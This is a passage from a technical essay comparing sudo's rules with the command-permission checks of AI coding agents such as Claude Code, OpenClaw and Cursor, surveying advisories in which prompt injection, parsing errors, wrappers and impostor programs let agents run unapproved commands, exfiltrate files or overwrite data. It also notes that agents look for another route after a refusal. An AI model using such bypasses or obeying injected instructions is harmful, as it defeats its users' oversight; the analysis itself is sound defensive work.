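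All four approaches concern what a program may start. Even with a perfect noexec, an editor running as root can open any file, so the user could change the password file or sudo's own rules without starting a second program. ANSSI considers letting someone write to arbitrary files as root much the same as making that person root.

### sudoedit: permission to change a file

Todd Miller, sudo's maintainer, announced a different solution for editors in 2004. Miller (2004), in *safe editing with sudo*, described a new command named `sudoedit`. The manual gives this example of a rule for it:

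`operator ALL = sudoedit /etc/motd`

The file `/etc/motd` holds the message that users see when they log in. The rule names this file but no editor. According to Debian's *SUDO(8)*, the manual page for the sudo command, sudo makes a temporary copy that the user owns and opens it in an editor running with only the user's own authority. When the user closes the editor, sudo copies the changed text back over the original and deletes the temporary file.

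Sudo uses root's authority only to copy one file out for editing and then back. If the user opens a shell or another file from the editor, the user's ordinary permissions apply. The administrator doesn't have to know which editor the user prefers or what its next version can do.

A rule that lets a user run an editor as root also lets them do anything else the editor can do as root. A `sudoedit` rule only lets them change one file, much like the capability that Hardy wanted callers to pass to the compiler in his confused deputy example.

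The protection depends on which file the user may edit and where that file is. A user who may edit sudo's own rules could grant themselves permission to do anything else. A user who can write to the directory containing the permitted file could replace the file with a link to another, so since version 1.8.16 sudo has refused by default to edit files in directories the user can write to.

Sudoedit has also had an argument-handling flaw. Users can choose their editor through an environment variable, and NIST's *CVE-2023-22809* records that sudo mishandled extra arguments in that variable, which let a local attacker add files to the list for editing. The design was sound, but the part of sudo that ran as root still determined from text which files the user wanted to edit. Version 1.9.12p2 fixed the flaw.

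### A known user and an unknown author

Most of this applies directly to agent products that compare commands with a list, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps a list of commands it treats as read-only. A `*` wildcard in an agent's rule may match more arguments than the rule's author expected, and a permitted program may start a forbidden one.

Accountability carries over less well to AI agents. Sudo normally asks users for their own passwords, logs both successful and refused attempts, and emails an administrator when someone not listed in the rules tries to use it. ANSSI recommends a separate named account for each administrator, so that an investigator can trace an action to a person. This accountability gives even an easily evaded rule some value. If Bill copies a shell to a new name to evade the rule, he knows he is breaking it, and his employer can discipline him.

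When an agent obeys a prompt injection, the log records the account of the user who started the agent, not the stranger who wrote the instructions. The user's employer also has no authority over that stranger. An advisory rule is therefore much less effective against prompt injection than against misuse by an employee. It may still prevent an agent's own mistakes, which is close to what Coggeshall and Spencer intended.

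Sudo is also safer by default. Its users lack root's rights, and the operating system enforces this however good or bad sudo's rules are, so a forgotten rule leaves someone unable to do a task. An agent usually has all of its user's rights already, so if the product's list omits a dangerous command, the operating system will not normally block it.

`sudoedit` works because the user and root are accounts with different rights, so the editor, a complicated program, can run with the user's lesser rights. This is harder to imitate in an agent product, which first has to set up a separate account with fewer rights or use system-level confinement. Sudo can run commands under such an account, since it can lower a command's rights as well as raise them. ANSSI's advice explicitly covers privileged users who run a command with fewer rights as a precaution. If an agent's search program ran under an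 account that could read one project and write nothing, a shell escape would give an attacker only that read access.

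## Claude Code: a list of commands assumed to be read-only

Many of the shell commands that Claude Code runs only read a project, for example by listing a folder, searching for a function name or sorting results. Asking the user about each one would be tiresome, and the commands look harmless, so Anthropic approved some in advance. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code asked before it changed a file or ran most commands, but it examined the text of each command and ran "safe commands like echo or cat" without asking.

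Removing needless prompts can also make the remaining ones more useful. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which users who constantly click "approve" stop reading what they approve. Its later figures support this worry. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing prompts with an automated check. But neither caveat explains why the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

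### Two flaws in the 2025 check

In 2025 the check began with an allowlist of program names. But few programs are harmless with every possible argument. `sort` can write its output to a file, and `find` can delete the files it finds. Claude Code therefore also had a denylist of options, enforced with patterns meant to exclude the dangerous ones. If a command used an allowed program and no denied option, it counted as read-only and ran without a prompt.

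CVE-2025-55284, from August 2025, is a public record of a flaw in this design. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". An attacker who could place instructions in content Claude Code was reading could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user for confirmation. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) credits the researcher wunderwuzzi23 with the discovery. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

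GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and judged that it endangered the confidentiality of data but not its integrity. This points to a weakness in the idea of a read-only list, because a command that changes nothing on the user's computer can still reveal what is there. The official label of command injection fits loosely, since the attacker didn't need to slip a second command into the first. The flaw is closer to MITRE's description of a program that lets an untrusted party supply the entire command.

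Another public record is CVE-2025-66032, from December 2025. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) attributes it to errors in parsing shell commands, which could let a command pass as read-only even though it ran an attacker's code. Exploiting it also required getting untrusted content into the model's context. GitHub rated it 8.7 because an attacker who can run code can change and destroy data as well as read it. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.93.

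GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) credits RyotaK, who had earlier found the BatBadBut flaw in Rust and other languages. RyotaK reported eight ways to bypass the check, and Anthropic replaced its blocklist of known-bad options with an allowlist.

### Permitted options instead of forbidden ones

A denylist of options protects users only if it is complete. Whoever writes it has to know every option that can write a file, start a program or contact another computer, for every permitted program and every version that users may have installed. They also have to anticipate each way of writing the option. Many programs accept any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option, and many let users combine single-letter options after one dash. Some programs also have a small built-in language, so a dangerous instruction may not look like an option.

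With a list of permitted options, an oversight leads to a refusal or a prompt instead. If Anthropic forgets a harmless option, or a new version of a program adds one, Claude Code asks the user about a command it could have run without asking. The mistake annoys the user but does no damage, and it gets noticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued. Whoever writes the list also needs to understand only the options on it.

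The check can still fail in several ways after this change. `sed`, a program for editing text, runs short scripts written in its own language, and a check that looked only at options would miss a script passed as an ordinary argument. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) records an error in how Claude Code parsed `sed` commands, which let a supposedly read-only command write to any file on the computer. Anthropic published this advisory about two weeks before the one for RyotaK's findings, but fixed the `sed` error in a later version (2.0.31) than the one that fixed those findings.

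Checking a command's options also depends on parsing them correctly. In February 2026 OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) described another parsing error, which let a `find` command start untrusted commands without the approval prompt. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.72. Of these four records, only the one for CVE-2025-55284 attributes the flaw to the contents of the list. The other three attribute it to parsing errors, which a better list can't fix.

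Finally, a program can do harm without any options. `cat` is read-only whether it prints a source file or a private key. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not pre-approve commands such as `curl` that contact the web, which makes it harder to send the key anywhere. This protection works only if no other pre-approved command can contact another computer.

### The current rules

By late 2026 the built-in list included `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and read-only forms of `git`. Users can't edit the list, but they can add rules that make Claude Code ask before running a listed command or refuse to run it. The current exceptions in Anthropic's documentation show how much a read-only command can do. `ps`, which lists running programs, triggers a prompt in Manual mode, where users review actions themselves, if its arguments might make it print environment variables, since these often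 hold passwords. Changing to another folder and running `git` there also triggers a prompt, because `git` can run scripts stored in that folder.

Another exception is for unquoted wildcards, which Bash may expand into a file name that looks like an option. Claude Code therefore asks before running programs such as `find` and `sort` with an unquoted star, but it runs `ls` with one without asking because no `ls` option can change anything. Claude Code also asks when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

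Users can write three kinds of rule for everything else. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If an organization denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, nobody can make an exception for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a forgotten allow rule from overriding a deny rule.

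Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. A prompt injection may change which command the model generates, but it can't stop Claude Code from applying a matching rule.

If a command line contains several commands, Claude Code splits it at the operators and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if each part matches an allow rule or is on the read-only list. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even a part inside a command substitution. When a user permanently approves such a line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

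When a command starts with certain wrappers (programs that launch other programs), such as `timeout`, `nice` or `nohup`, Claude Code checks the command inside. An allow rule for `npm test *` therefore also permits `timeout 30 npm test`. An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* page listed only five such wrappers and one form of `xargs`. The current version adds three that are part of the shell itself.

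Claude Code treats `watch`, `setsid`, `ionice` and `flock` more strictly. The user has to approve the exact command, because a general allow rule such as `watch *` doesn't cover it. Likewise, `find *` doesn't cover searches that delete files, write files or run commands. Claude Code doesn't apply this restriction to development tools such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`, nor does it check the inner command separately. An allow rule for `devbox run *` permits any command that follows those words, so Anthropic advises users to write one rule for each inner command.

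The star in a rule matches any text, including spaces, much like the star in a sudo rule's arguments. `git log *` therefore permits any `git log` command, and `git *` permits any Git command. The older page included `git * main` in its sample allow rules, although that rule permits more than it appears to. The current page warns against it because the star also matches the subcommand and any options before it, including one that makes Git run another program. Claude Code now displays a warning at startup if it finds such a rule.

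Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match if the command has an option before the address or uses `https` instead of `http`. When an allow rule fails to match, the user normally gets a prompt, but when a deny rule fails to match, the prohibition doesn't apply and the outcome depends on another rule or the permission mode. According to the documentation, a deny rule therefore covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

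This limitation matters even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, observes that agents by design look for another route after a refusal, and asks what "deny" then means. An agent that can't run a program in its usual form may try another form. For web access, Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing a separate fetching tool to open only named domains. It recommends adding a sandbox when the restriction has to hold, since a deny rule checks only the text of a command.

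### Eighty patterns, then one

Writing good rules takes time, and many users give up. In *Stop asking me*, a developer describes preparing a software release when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time to read some server logs. The developer had first tried to prevent such interruptions by building templates with more than 80 patterns, which took a week of trying different colons, spaces and wildcards. Claude Code still asked for permission, often for lines that combined several commands.

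The developer eventually replaced the patterns with a rule allowing every shell command, along with three deny rules against deleting the whole disk or the user's home folder. This stopped the prompts, but it is structured like subtracting commands from `ALL` in sudo, and the developer acknowledges that the deny rules don't protect a cloud account, a database or a messaging service.

The developer had put a great deal of work into the detailed patterns, but they were not especially safe either. One permitted everything Google's cloud tool `gcloud` could do, which includes changing servers as well as reading their logs. Another permitted any Python program.

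Approving commands one at a time also bloated one project's settings file, which had accumulated 226 saved approvals. Some contained API tokens, the secret keys that give access to online services. The developer switched to a six-line list, but two weeks later the file had more than 130 detailed entries again, because the developer had resumed approving commands without noticing that the file was growing.

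Such a file is not a reliable record of what its owner wants. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may reflect these conditions more than trust, yet a saved approval becomes a permanent rule even if the user was tired when they gave it.

The developer still prefers broad shell access for development work, but treats deployment and sending messages as separate decisions. A September 2026 revision adds a narrower example, in which Claude Code may run only `npm run build` and must run it in a sandbox. Even this rule has a gap, because a file in the project defines what the build command does, so the same command can start a different program in another project.

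Anthropic's figures suggest that broad rules are common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. The careful handling of `find` and `sort` protects users only while they tolerate its refusals, and these users had removed much of that protection.

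Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions that the user would otherwise review. It became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest allow rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier, but it keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`.

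The built-in list still matters in auto mode. Under Anthropic's decision order, Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then approves read-only actions, and sends most of the rest to the classifier. If Claude Code wrongly treats a command as read-only, the command may run without the classifier reviewing it.

### Zed's version

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has no list of pre-approved terminal commands, according to its *Tool Permissions*. By default it asks before running each command, even one that only lists files, until the user writes a rule or changes the default. This avoids the kind of mistake behind CVE-2025-55284, but users face the frequent prompts that led Anthropic to create its list.

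As in Claude Code, Zed's deny rules take precedence over rules that require confirmation, which take precedence over allow rules. Zed also splits chained commands and checks each part. It has a small built-in denylist that no setting can override, which blocks the recursive deletion of directories such as the home folder. According to the documentation, Zed has no other built-in rules.

The main difference is that Zed's patterns are regular expressions, which the sudo manual recommends over wildcards, so a user can specify exactly what may follow a command's name. Zed also provides a tool for testing a rule before relying on it. But its sample allow rules mostly specify only how a command begins. One permits `cat` followed by a space, so the agent can print any file that the user can read. Regular expressions help only if the person writing the rule also specifies the arguments, and the developer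 with 80 patterns had found even program names too much to maintain.

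## OpenClaw and Cursor: wrappers, aliases and changed settings

Most rules in Claude Code and Zed begin with a command's name, such as `find`. The shell has to work out what that name refers to before it can run the command. If someone can influence that step, an approved name can start an unapproved program.

### How a name becomes a program

Bash looks for an alias first, then a reserved word, a shell function, a built-in command, a remembered location and finally a file on the search path. Ramey (2016), who maintains Bash, gave this order on the project's mailing list.

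In an example from GNU's *Aliases*, `ls` is an alias for `ls -F`, but an alias can stand for any text the shell accepts, including several commands. Bash normally ignores aliases unless the session is interactive, meaning that a person is typing into it. Aliases therefore affect an agent only if the agent product starts an interactive shell or turns aliases on.

Reserved words such as `if` belong to the shell's grammar. A function is a short script stored under a name, and a built-in command is one that Bash runs itself without starting another program. The command for changing folders has to be built in because a separate program couldn't change Bash's working folder. According to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, functions and built-in commands take precedence over files, so a function named `find` runs instead of the program `find`.

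If Bash still has no match, it searches the folders listed in the environment variable `PATH`, runs the first program with the right name, and saves its location for next time. If the search fails, Bash runs a function reserved for that situation, if one is defined, so even a misspelt command can run code. A name that contains a slash, such as `/usr/bin/find`, skips this whole process because it already identifies one file.

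Environment variables can also change what the program does once it starts. Some only set the language of its messages, but others specify a second program for it to start, like the variable that chooses the editor for `sudoedit`. The effect of a rule that permits `find` by name therefore depends on the aliases, functions, folders and variables in place when the command runs.

### OpenClaw's safe bins

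OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as Slack and WhatsApp. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the agent received more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch as OpenClaw in January 2026.

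OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox or directly on a real computer, called the host. For host commands, the owner can have OpenClaw refuse everything, permit only listed commands, ask about unlisted ones, send unlisted ones to an automatic reviewer, or run everything. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default is to run everything without approval prompts. The checks described below therefore protect only owners who have chosen a stricter policy.

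An ordinary allowlist entry lets a program run with any arguments unless the owner adds a limit. Safe bins are a narrower permission for programs that only filter text ("bin" is short for binary, a compiled program). Suppose an agent counts a project's Python files by sending the output of `find` to `wc`, which counts lines. The owner has to list `find` but not `wc`, because `wc` is a safe bin.

Like most filters, `wc` can also open files named in its arguments. OpenClaw therefore rejects file arguments and anything that looks like a path, so a safe bin can work only on text that another command sends it. Each safe bin also has a profile that determines which options it accepts. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* describes the feature as a shortcut for text filters and warns owners not to use it as a general list of trusted programs.

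The default list of safe bins has shrunk as the developers learned more about the programs on it. An early 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists nine programs: `jq`, `grep`, `cut`, `sort`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. By 19 February OpenClaw had removed `grep` and `sort`, although owners can add them back. It later removed `jq`, which extracts values from structured data. Owners can't add `jq` back as a safe bin, because it can read environment variables and load code from other files. The same ban covers `sed` and `awk`.

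### Text that changed after the check

The safe-bins check had a flaw that GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) records in an advisory dated 18 February. OpenClaw looked for file names in a command's arguments and then gave the command to a shell, which expanded wildcards and variables. An argument that didn't look like a path during the check could become one afterwards, so a safe bin could read local files without a prompt. GitLab lists the severity as 5.7 out of 10, which is medium, and notes that the default settings at the time didn't expose the flaw. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.14. (The version numbers begin with the year and month.)

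According to its current documentation, OpenClaw now makes the shell treat a safe bin's arguments as literal text, so the shell doesn't expand `*` into filenames. This is a more reliable fix than extending a list of forbidden characters, because the program receives the same arguments that OpenClaw checked.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe two related flaws that OpenClaw repaired between 22 and 24 February. In the first, OpenClaw joined the lines of a multi-line command differently from the shell, so a nested command could escape the check. OpenClaw now treats such a command as one it can't analyse, so the allowlist doesn't approve it. In the second, OpenClaw didn't recognize abbreviated forms of forbidden options. It now works out each option's full name first and rejects any that is unknown or ambiguous.

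### Programs that launch other programs

`env` is a wrapper that starts another program with altered environment variables. GitLab's *GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r* (2026) records that OpenClaw checked such a wrapper's name against the allowlist but didn't fully examine the command inside, so an owner who permitted `env` also permitted programs that were not on the list. The advisory, published on 3 March, rates the severity as 6.5 (medium). From version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw checked the program inside the wrapper, much as Claude Code does for `timeout` and a few others.

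To identify the program inside a wrapper, OpenClaw has to interpret the wrapper's arguments exactly as the wrapper will. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a case in which OpenClaw's check identified a harmless inner program, but the wrapper interpreted the same arguments differently and started something else. This advisory also appeared on 3 March, rated 5.7.

Before version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw checked its own interpretation of a command and then ran the original. The fix in that version makes it prepare a single argument list, which it both checks and runs. If a wrapper's features make this unreliable, OpenClaw blocks automatic approval. OpenClaw can still misinterpret a command and run the wrong one, but it will have checked the command it runs.

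A wrapper can also contain another wrapper. GitLab's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* (2026), another advisory from 3 March, reports that OpenClaw could start a shell without showing the prompt it should have when commands were nested too deeply for part of its check to follow.

In June an advisory described the opposite mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) reports that OpenClaw sometimes checked only the inner command, even though the wrapper also ran and could have effects of its own. OSV's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) rates the flaw low, at 2.3, and lists 2026.5.26 as the fixed version. A check on a wrapped command has to cover both programs, since either can do something the owner didn't permit.

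OpenClaw's Mac app had a separate implementation of the check, written in Swift. OSV's *CVE-2026-53861* (2026) records that the Swift check failed to recognize some ways of giving a shell a command to run. The flaw was rated medium severity (5.3), and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.6. With two implementations, the developers have to make every repair twice and make both match the shell's behavior.

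### Programs without a profile

Owners can add their own programs to the safe bins. If an added program had no profile, OpenClaw used to apply a lenient general one. If the program was an interpreter such as Python, the general profile could let an agent supply code as an argument, which the interpreter would then run.

GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026), dated 3 March, rates this flaw 4.3 (medium). An installation was vulnerable only if its owner had put an interpreter on a list meant for text filters. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25445 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) rates the same flaw 2.3 (low) under a newer version of the scoring system.

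In version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw removed the general profile and began requiring each program to have its own explicit profile to qualify as a safe bin.

OpenClaw's security audit also warns about interpreters without profiles, and a repair tool can create blank profiles for other programs. The owner is supposed to review and tighten these blank profiles. Interpreters on the ordinary allowlist remain a risk. A setting that is off by default makes OpenClaw ask before an interpreter runs code supplied on the command line.

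OpenClaw's ordinary allowlist was also too lenient on Linux and macOS. An owner could attach a pattern to an entry to limit the program's arguments, but OpenClaw ignored the pattern and accepted any arguments, according to GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-53853. Owners would have had little reason to notice, because the commands they meant to allow still ran.

### An impostor with the right name

The safe-bins check also relied on the search path, so an attacker's program could pass it by having the same name as a safe bin. The flaw affected versions from 2026.1.21 until the fix in 2026.2.19. GitLab's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026), dated 3 March, rates it high, at 7.5.

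By version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw accepted safe bins only from a fixed list of trusted folders. But the list included folders where package managers install software, and an ordinary user account can often write to those folders. OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* (2026) explains that OpenClaw checked only whether a program was in a trusted folder, so an impostor program placed there would pass.

Version 2026.2.24 reduced the default list to `/bin` and `/usr/bin`, which hold the operating system's programs. An owner who keeps a safe bin elsewhere has to add its folder. OpenClaw also no longer trusts a folder merely because it is on the search path. A fixed location is much stronger evidence of a program's identity than its name, as long as the agent and anyone influencing it can't write there.

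OSV scores this flaw 5.7 (medium) under the older system and 7.0 (high) under the newer one. The missing-profile flaw dropped from medium to low under the newer system. The labels are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they are too rough for fine comparisons.

### Approvals that covered the next command

OpenClaw's approval prompt lets the user allow a command permanently. Like the check itself, this approval could apply to a wrapper instead of the program inside it. Suppose a user permanently approved a test run under `timeout`, which stops a program after a set time. OpenClaw could save the approval for `timeout` and later run a different program under it without prompting the user.

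Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25109 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) dates the advisory to 2 March and rates the flaw medium, at 6.4. Version 2026.2.22 repaired it by saving the inner program's location for five known wrappers. If OpenClaw couldn't identify the inner program safely, it saved nothing.

This worked only for wrappers that the developers had thought of. BusyBox, for example, is a single program that contains many common tools and uses its first argument to choose which one to run. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw had no way to handle such programs and needed a new module for them. They consider this the clearest evidence that the original developers had assumed a closed set of wrappers.

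The problem returned on 31 March with another unlisted wrapper. OSV's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026) rates the flaw high, at 7.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41390* (2026) is its CVE record. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this flaw and a similar one, rated 7.0, in OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026). OpenClaw treated any wrapper missing from its list of known wrappers as an ordinary program and trusted it accordingly, which is the usual weakness of a denylist.

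Since version 2026.8.1, each new permanent approval in OpenClaw applies only to the exact arguments the user approved and the folder in which they approved them. Approvals saved by earlier versions stop working after the upgrade, so users have to grant them again, but rules they wrote by hand are unaffected. It now matters much less whether OpenClaw recognizes every wrapper, because approving one command under `timeout` no longer approves a different one.

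Exact approvals lead to more prompts. A user who approves a search in one project is asked again in the next project, or when a single word of the search changes. Users in Anthropic's study quickly stopped rejecting dangerous commands, so careless clicking may undo some of the security gained from exact approvals.

### Commands that changed after approval

A one-time approval can also fail if the product runs something other than what the user approved. OpenClaw introduced one such flaw while trying to make approvals safer. Version 2026.3.1 replaced the first item of an approved command with the full path of the program it had identified. For a wrapped command, this was the path of the inner program, which changed the meaning of the remaining arguments. A local script could then run instead of the approved command.

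OSV's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) classifies this flaw as argument injection and rates it 6.7 (medium). OpenClaw published the advisory on 3 March and fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.2. To exploit it, an attacker had to influence the command, place a file in the working folder and have the user approve the request. The mistake resembles the one in PHPMailer's first fix, where a sensible precaution failed because of how another part of the program handled the same text.

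The approval prompt could also be misleading. OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026), published on 13 March and rated high severity, describes prompts that showed only the command inside a wrapper, although OpenClaw ran the wrapper too. From version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw tied approval to the exact argument list and showed the inner command only as an additional preview. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) described how the approval screen shortened very long commands, so a user could approve a command after seeing only its harmless beginning.

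Even after the March repair, OpenClaw could approve one argument list and build a different one for execution. *CVE-2026-53822* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is dated 12 June and rates the flaw's severity as high (8.8). GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) attributes the flaw to how OpenClaw handled shell wrappers and lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version.

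The current design binds an approval to the arguments, the working folder and the environment. On the main OpenClaw computer, OpenClaw also records the identity of each program in the chain before the review and checks it again before launch. If someone has put a new program of the same name earlier on the search path since the first check, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. For programs that could be overwritten, it also compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents.

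A script file can change while the command that runs it stays the same. OpenClaw tries to identify the one local file that an approved command will run, and it refuses the command if that file has changed. It also refuses if it can't identify exactly one file. For such cases, the documentation recommends using a sandbox or a separate computer, or explicitly deciding to trust the program more broadly.

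Sudo makes a similar check after the kernel has loaded the program, while OpenClaw checks just before launch. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a gap for commands sent to a second computer. OpenClaw starts checking programs inside a shell wrapper only when the approved command arrives there, so it can't detect a program replaced while the user was deciding whether to approve the command.

### Cursor: a changed environment

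Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*, versions before 2.3 could run certain built-in shell commands that were not on the allowlist without the user's approval, so a prompt injection could change environment variables that affected approved commands run later.

MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), dated 14 January, describes a flaw that GitHub rated high, at 7.2, and that Cursor fixed in version 2.3. In the record, CISA listed no exploitation at the time but judged that a successful attack could give total control.

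Built-in commands are easy to overlook when writing an allowlist because they run inside the shell, and people tend to think of an allowlist as a list of programs. Checking an approved program's location and arguments wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since neither had to change. OpenClaw's current rules handle environment variables separately. An allowlist match alone is never enough to approve a command that begins by setting a variable, and a request using a shell wrapper can change only a few variables, such as those for language and terminal colours.

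Cursor tells users that its allowlist is "best-effort" and not a security guarantee. By August 2026 it had added a sandbox and a classifier, both described in Cursor's *Run Modes*. In Auto-review mode, shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its file and network limits, and the classifier reviews those that need more access. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to run it outside, again subject to review. Cursor warns that the classifier isn't a security boundary either, because it can make mistakes. The sandbox is the more relevant protection against a changed environment, since its limits still apply when an approved program behaves unexpectedly.

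### Bad design or close scrutiny

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the check on commands, 121 concerned the central connection between OpenClaw's components, and 119 concerned its links to messaging services.

Close scrutiny explains part of this total, so a product with fewer advisories isn't necessarily safer. OpenClaw became popular before it had a mature process for handling security reports, and researchers quickly took an interest. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories in about two weeks, and another 150 followed before the end of February. OpenClaw credits one researcher, tdjackey, with reporting at least three of the flaws described above. It also published separate advisories for closely related mistakes, which raises the count.

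Automated counts of findings are even less reliable. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings, but automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false positives. Most of these false positives concerned the privileges of extensions, and OpenClaw trusts extensions by design.

Several of the command-check flaws were of medium severity, and some required an unusual configuration or the ability to write to particular folders. They mattered mainly to owners who had turned on an allowlist or approvals. The current default for host commands doesn't use an allowlist, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection has none to bypass. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, advises users to be ready to add their own safeguards because OpenClaw's built-in controls are limited.

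OpenClaw's maintainers describe approvals as "best-effort guardrails" that reduce accidents. That description is fair, but an owner who lists permitted commands will reasonably expect other commands not to run.

OpenClaw kept making the same mistakes, and scrutiny doesn't explain why. It repaired permanent approvals for wrappers in February and again in March. It tied approvals to exact arguments in March but still had a mismatch to fix in May. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three of the February flaws to the same assumption, that software can determine what a command will do by parsing its text. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reaches a similar view from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues, attributing OpenClaw's problems to recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs.

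Other tools share OpenClaw's design problem. Claude Code's advisories include several parsing errors of the same kind, and Cursor's allowlist also didn't cover part of what the shell could do. Researchers found more examples in OpenClaw partly because they looked harder there.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is a check that interprets each command as the shell will. OpenClaw would have to reproduce the rules of the shell, the wrappers and the programs' options, which is roughly what its developers have been doing one repair at a time. The second, simpler remedy is to run allowlisted programs directly from an argument list, without a shell. This would remove the flaws caused by expansion and by commands split across lines, but not the problems with wrappers, impostors or missing profiles, since `env`, for example, can start another program without a shell.

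## Typed tools that pass text on: a Git server and a file search

When commands run without a shell, the agent still writes the command line. A typed tool has a fixed purpose and named parameters, each limited to a declared kind of value. The agent fills in the parameters, and the tool's code builds the command. An agent that has only a typed search tool can't ask for `env` or Python, because no parameter accepts a program name.

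How much protection a typed tool gives depends on what its parameters accept. A parameter that accepts any text can carry an option or a file name, while one that accepts only whole numbers can't. If the tool copies that text into a program's argument list, the agent is writing part of the command line again. Anthropic's Git server and Google's Antigravity editor both had tools with this flaw. In Antigravity, one text field in a file search gave an attacker nearly as much power as a shell.

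### A version name that Git read as an option

In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Anthropic maintains an official one for Git, `mcp-server-git`, whose tools correspond to ordinary Git commands. For example, `git_diff` shows how the code differs between versions, and `git_checkout` switches the project to another version.

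Glama's *git_diff*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the repaired code of the first tool. The tool has three parameters: the project's folder, the version to compare (called `target`), and the number of unchanged lines to show around each change. The last must be a whole number. The folder and the target are typed as plain text, even though very few strings name a version.

Before the fix, the server put the target directly into Git's argument list, so Git treated a target that began with a dash as an option. Some of Git's options write files, and a caller could use this to overwrite arbitrary files, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), published on 17 December. The server's developers had assumed that the target would always name a version, much as Git's own developers had assumed eight years earlier that a host name would always name a host.

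GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates the flaw 7.1 (high), with a high impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality. A tool for viewing differences could destroy files, whereas in Claude Code's CVE-2025-55284 a supposedly read-only command could reveal data but not change it. The current code labels `git_diff` as read-only and non-destructive, but the label is only the developer's declaration and doesn't restrict what the tool's code or Git can do.

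The security company Cyata found the flaw and described it in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. An attacker didn't need access to the victim's computer, because a prompt injection in a project's documentation or a web page could supply the harmful value. Cyata reported the flaw in July 2025. Anthropic accepted the report in September and committed a fix in December. NVD's record lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but GitLab's later entry lists 2025.12.18, which is safer to rely on.

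### Checking what a value means

The repaired tool first refuses any target that begins with a dash. It then looks the target up in the project and refuses it if it doesn't name a real version. It runs Git only if the target passes both checks.

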